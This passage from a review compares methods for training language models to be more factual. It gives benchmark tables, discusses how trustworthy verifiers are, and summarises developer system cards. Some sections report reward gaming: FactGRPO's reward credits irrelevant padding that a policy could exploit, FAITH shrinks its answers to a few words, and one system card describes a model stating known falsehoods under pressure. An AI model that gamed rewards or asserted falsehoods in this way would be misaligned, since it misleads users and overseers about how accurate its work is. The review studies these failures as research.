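Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o graded 1,000 SimpleQA answers and 817 TruthfulQA answers, and VeriScore checked about 490 biographies and 250 answers to fact-seeking instructions. In the table, the share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two shares. In the biography columns, only supported claims that are relevant to the prompt earn credit.

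| Model | SimpleQA: correct / abstaining / wrong | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: supported claims | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 / 81.2 / 15.4 | 41.6% | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 85.1 / 11.7 | 42.4% | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 81.3 / 15.5 | 43.5% | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 82.2 / 14.6 | 40.3% | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
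| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 41.4 / 53.4 | 23.1% | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 0.0 / 95.1 | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the original model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision on biographies, which is an artifact because its biographies averaged three words. The other, FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F1@20, stops being significant if $K$ rises from 20 to 23.

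The losses were much larger. FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH about 25. On SimpleQA, both gave slightly more correct answers than the original model but far more wrong ones, because they abstained less. KnowRL's biographies became significantly less precise.

FLAME shows the opposite pattern on SimpleQA, where its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it declined to answer more often, while its overall accuracy barely changed. Lin and colleagues had noticed that FLAME abstained more or gave less detailed answers when questions were unfamiliar. Wrong answers fell from 15.4% to 11.7% of all questions, which is an improvement for users who prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

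### Where the changes came from

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the design of the reward matters more than whether training is online or offline. Neither the online nor the offline methods, as a group, did better than the original model. The two methods with large losses both trained online, but their training had also changed the format of the model's answers.

Their tests of the supervised stages make even the role of the reward less certain. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO scored 23.6% before reinforcement learning and 23.1% after it, correcting 38 answers but getting 42 wrong that had been right. FAITH scored 16.5% before and 17.0% after. On the short questions, no method's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points after its supervised stage. FAITH's biographies had already shrunk from 274 words to 3 in the supervised stage, which used the short reference answers from question-answering datasets.

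The rewards were still poor measures of factuality. When Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward, FLAME's reward gave higher scores to the original model's answers than to those of the model trained with FLAME. KnowRL's reward could score little on open-ended prompts, because the model never used the required tags and most of those prompts don't name a Wikipedia page to check against.

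FactGRPO's reward still gave credit for true claims that don't answer the question. One answer, about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, began by stating that the model had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. It scored 0.93 for factuality. The relevance term is worth at most 0.1, too little to correct this. The reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims in a biography.

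This shows that a policy could exploit the reward, but the evidence that FactGRPO learned to do so is weaker. Irrelevant true claims appeared in 36% of its biographies, at the bottom of the 36–46% range for models that wrote full answers. Counting only relevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4 points, compared with 7 for the original model. On the fact-seeking instructions, it lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points and the original model's by 13. Padding may have increased on those instructions, but much of it was present before training.

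### How far the scores can be trusted

Small choices in the evaluation changed the scores more than any method did. For every model that wrote full answers, requiring relevance lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on the instructions. This filter dropped FactGRPO from the highest precision on the instructions to a tie with KnowRL for the lowest among the models that wrote full answers.

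The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, so some apparent hallucinations were claims that the article didn't cover. The order of the methods also changed, with FLAME and FactGRPO moving from below the original model to above it.

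Other parts of the measurement were unstable too:

- VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from the same answer less than half the time. It also counted near-duplicates separately, so one biography earned credit twice for calling its subject a community leader.
- The original model's F1 on biographies ranged from 0.442 with $K$ at 5 to 0.331 with $K$ at 29. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had avoided this problem by reporting the number of supported claims instead of recall.
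- Answers with no claims scored zero. Leaving them out raised FAITH's precision on the instructions from 10.1% to 78.1%.
- A second judge model changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA, although the large losses remained.

Two of the researchers also labeled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on whether web evidence supported a claim 78% of the time. Where they agreed, their labels matched VeriScore's verdict on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those rates held for all the original model's biography claims, its precision before the relevance filter would be roughly 57% rather than the measured 35%. The relevance filter made similar mistakes. The researchers judged only 55% of the claims it had removed to be irrelevant, so padding does less harm than the filtered results suggest.

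*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found the same weakness in a different verifier. The paper tested four versions of a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines. The verifier flagged between 141 and 157 claims as hallucinated in each version, but in the best case only 50.6% of the flagged claims were hallucinated. Trusting the verifier would therefore have roughly doubled the apparent number of hallucinations. A reward based on such a verifier would penalize many true claims.

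### Evidence about the form of the label

The five methods cover ranked, binary, three-way and graded labels, and none clearly outperformed the others. This doesn't show that the form of the label makes no difference, because the methods also differed in their training data, supervised stage and definition of a good answer. The preference or reward stage also barely changed the models, so the labels had little chance to affect the results.

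The study also tested some methods under less favorable conditions than they were designed for. FactGRPO again had only a tenth of its published training. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but the study used answers from the older Llama-2-70B. Earlier experiments showed that training on another model's answers can be much less effective. Every result comes from a single run on one 8-billion-parameter model with small adapters. The study didn't include Binary RAR (the all-or-nothing reward) or TruthRL (the three-way reward), which have some of the strongest published results.

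KnowRL's own ablation isolates the form of the label better. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with different parts of the reward and tested each version on 300 SimpleQA questions and 300 Chinese ones. The shares of correct answers are computed from the other two:

| Reward, besides formatting | SimpleQA: correct / abstaining / wrong | Chinese questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|
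| None | 2.0 / 24.0 / 74.0 | 74.3% |
| Graded, for the reasoning | 2.0 / 17.3 / 80.7 | 75.3% |
| Three-way, for the answer | 2.0 / 37.3 / 60.7 | 41.0% |
| Both | 1.7 / 40.7 / 57.7 | 58.3% |
| Both, with −1 for abstaining | 1.0 / 20.3 / 78.7 | 84.3% |

The three-way label accounts for almost all of the fall in wrong answers. The graded label alone slightly increased wrong answers, and adding it to the three-way label helped a little in English but made the Chinese results much worse. Penalizing abstentions as heavily as wrong answers removed the benefit. The number of correct SimpleQA answers stayed between 3 and 6 out of 300, so the training changed when the model answered but added no measurable knowledge.

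Dong and colleagues also compare their reward with a binary one, and report that theirs adds more precision during PPO. In their results for Llama-3-8B, their reward adds about 1.5 points and the binary reward adds 0.5 (the text gives 0.7). For Mistral-7B, the binary reward adds more, 4.2 points against 0.6, mostly because of one dataset. The two methods also use different prompts, and FAITH's bonus shouldn't affect which answer to a question is best, so the comparison provides little evidence about finer labels.

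### Tests by the makers of rival methods

Researchers also test existing methods when they run them as baselines for their own. They have less reason than the inventors to make these methods perform well, but their results help show which effects recur.

Two other groups also found that a three-way reward reduces wrong answers. When Ren and colleagues trained two reasoning models with TruthRL, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 76.3% to 56.0% for one model and from 78.0% to 61.0% for the other. Correct answers stayed at 2.3% for the first and fell from 1.7% to 1.3% for the second. Gao and colleagues used a three-way reward and found fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones.

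Ranked labels gave less consistent results. In the same tests by Ren and colleagues, FactTune reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA for both models but increased them on the Chinese questions. Ordinary DPO, with answers from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 as the preferred ones, raised the rate of wrong answers on both sets by 9 to 11 points. Dong and colleagues tried DPO on factuality pairs built in the style of FLAME. Average precision was 2.9 points higher than with supervised fine-tuning for Llama-3-8B, but 0.6 points lower for Mistral-7B.

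FLAME's supervised stage also did not improve on standard fine-tuning in a separate test. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen3-4B on 3,468 prompts. The resulting model had a FActScore of 33.4 on 500 biographies, compared with 34.1 for standard fine-tuning. On a second set of questions, about people, places and things, both scored 74.4.

Becker and colleagues' own method, Recall Rewrite, removes facts from the training answers if the model can't reliably recall them. It scored 76.4 on the biographies, but their version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully supported, and the model refused 252 of the 500 prompts. In the biographies it did write, 56.2% of claims were supported, up from 36.0% with standard fine-tuning, but the total number of supported claims fell by half. Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to the model being more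 cautious. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B did about as well, scoring 79.3 with 243 refusals and more than twice as many supported claims as the Recall Rewrite model.

### What developers disclose

These experiments use small open models. For the largest commercial models, outsiders depend mainly on system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. The system cards for two leading models of September 2026, both since replaced by newer versions, include some results on factual accuracy but little information about how training produced them.

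OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The test measures whether the model's new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI says that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings, but shows the size of the difference only in a chart. The test uses unusually difficult conversations, so its error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

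Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The card's training section says that the model learns to reason through reinforcement learning, but not whether the labels for factual answers are binary, graded or ranked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to documents, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. The card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to state things it knows are false. Anthropic describes hallucination in a smaller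 model, Claude Sonnet 5, as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

In its account of training, the Fable card mentions crowd workers who help improve the models through "preference selection". Choosing between answers produces ranked labels, but the card doesn't state there whether the workers judge factual accuracy or what other labels the training uses.
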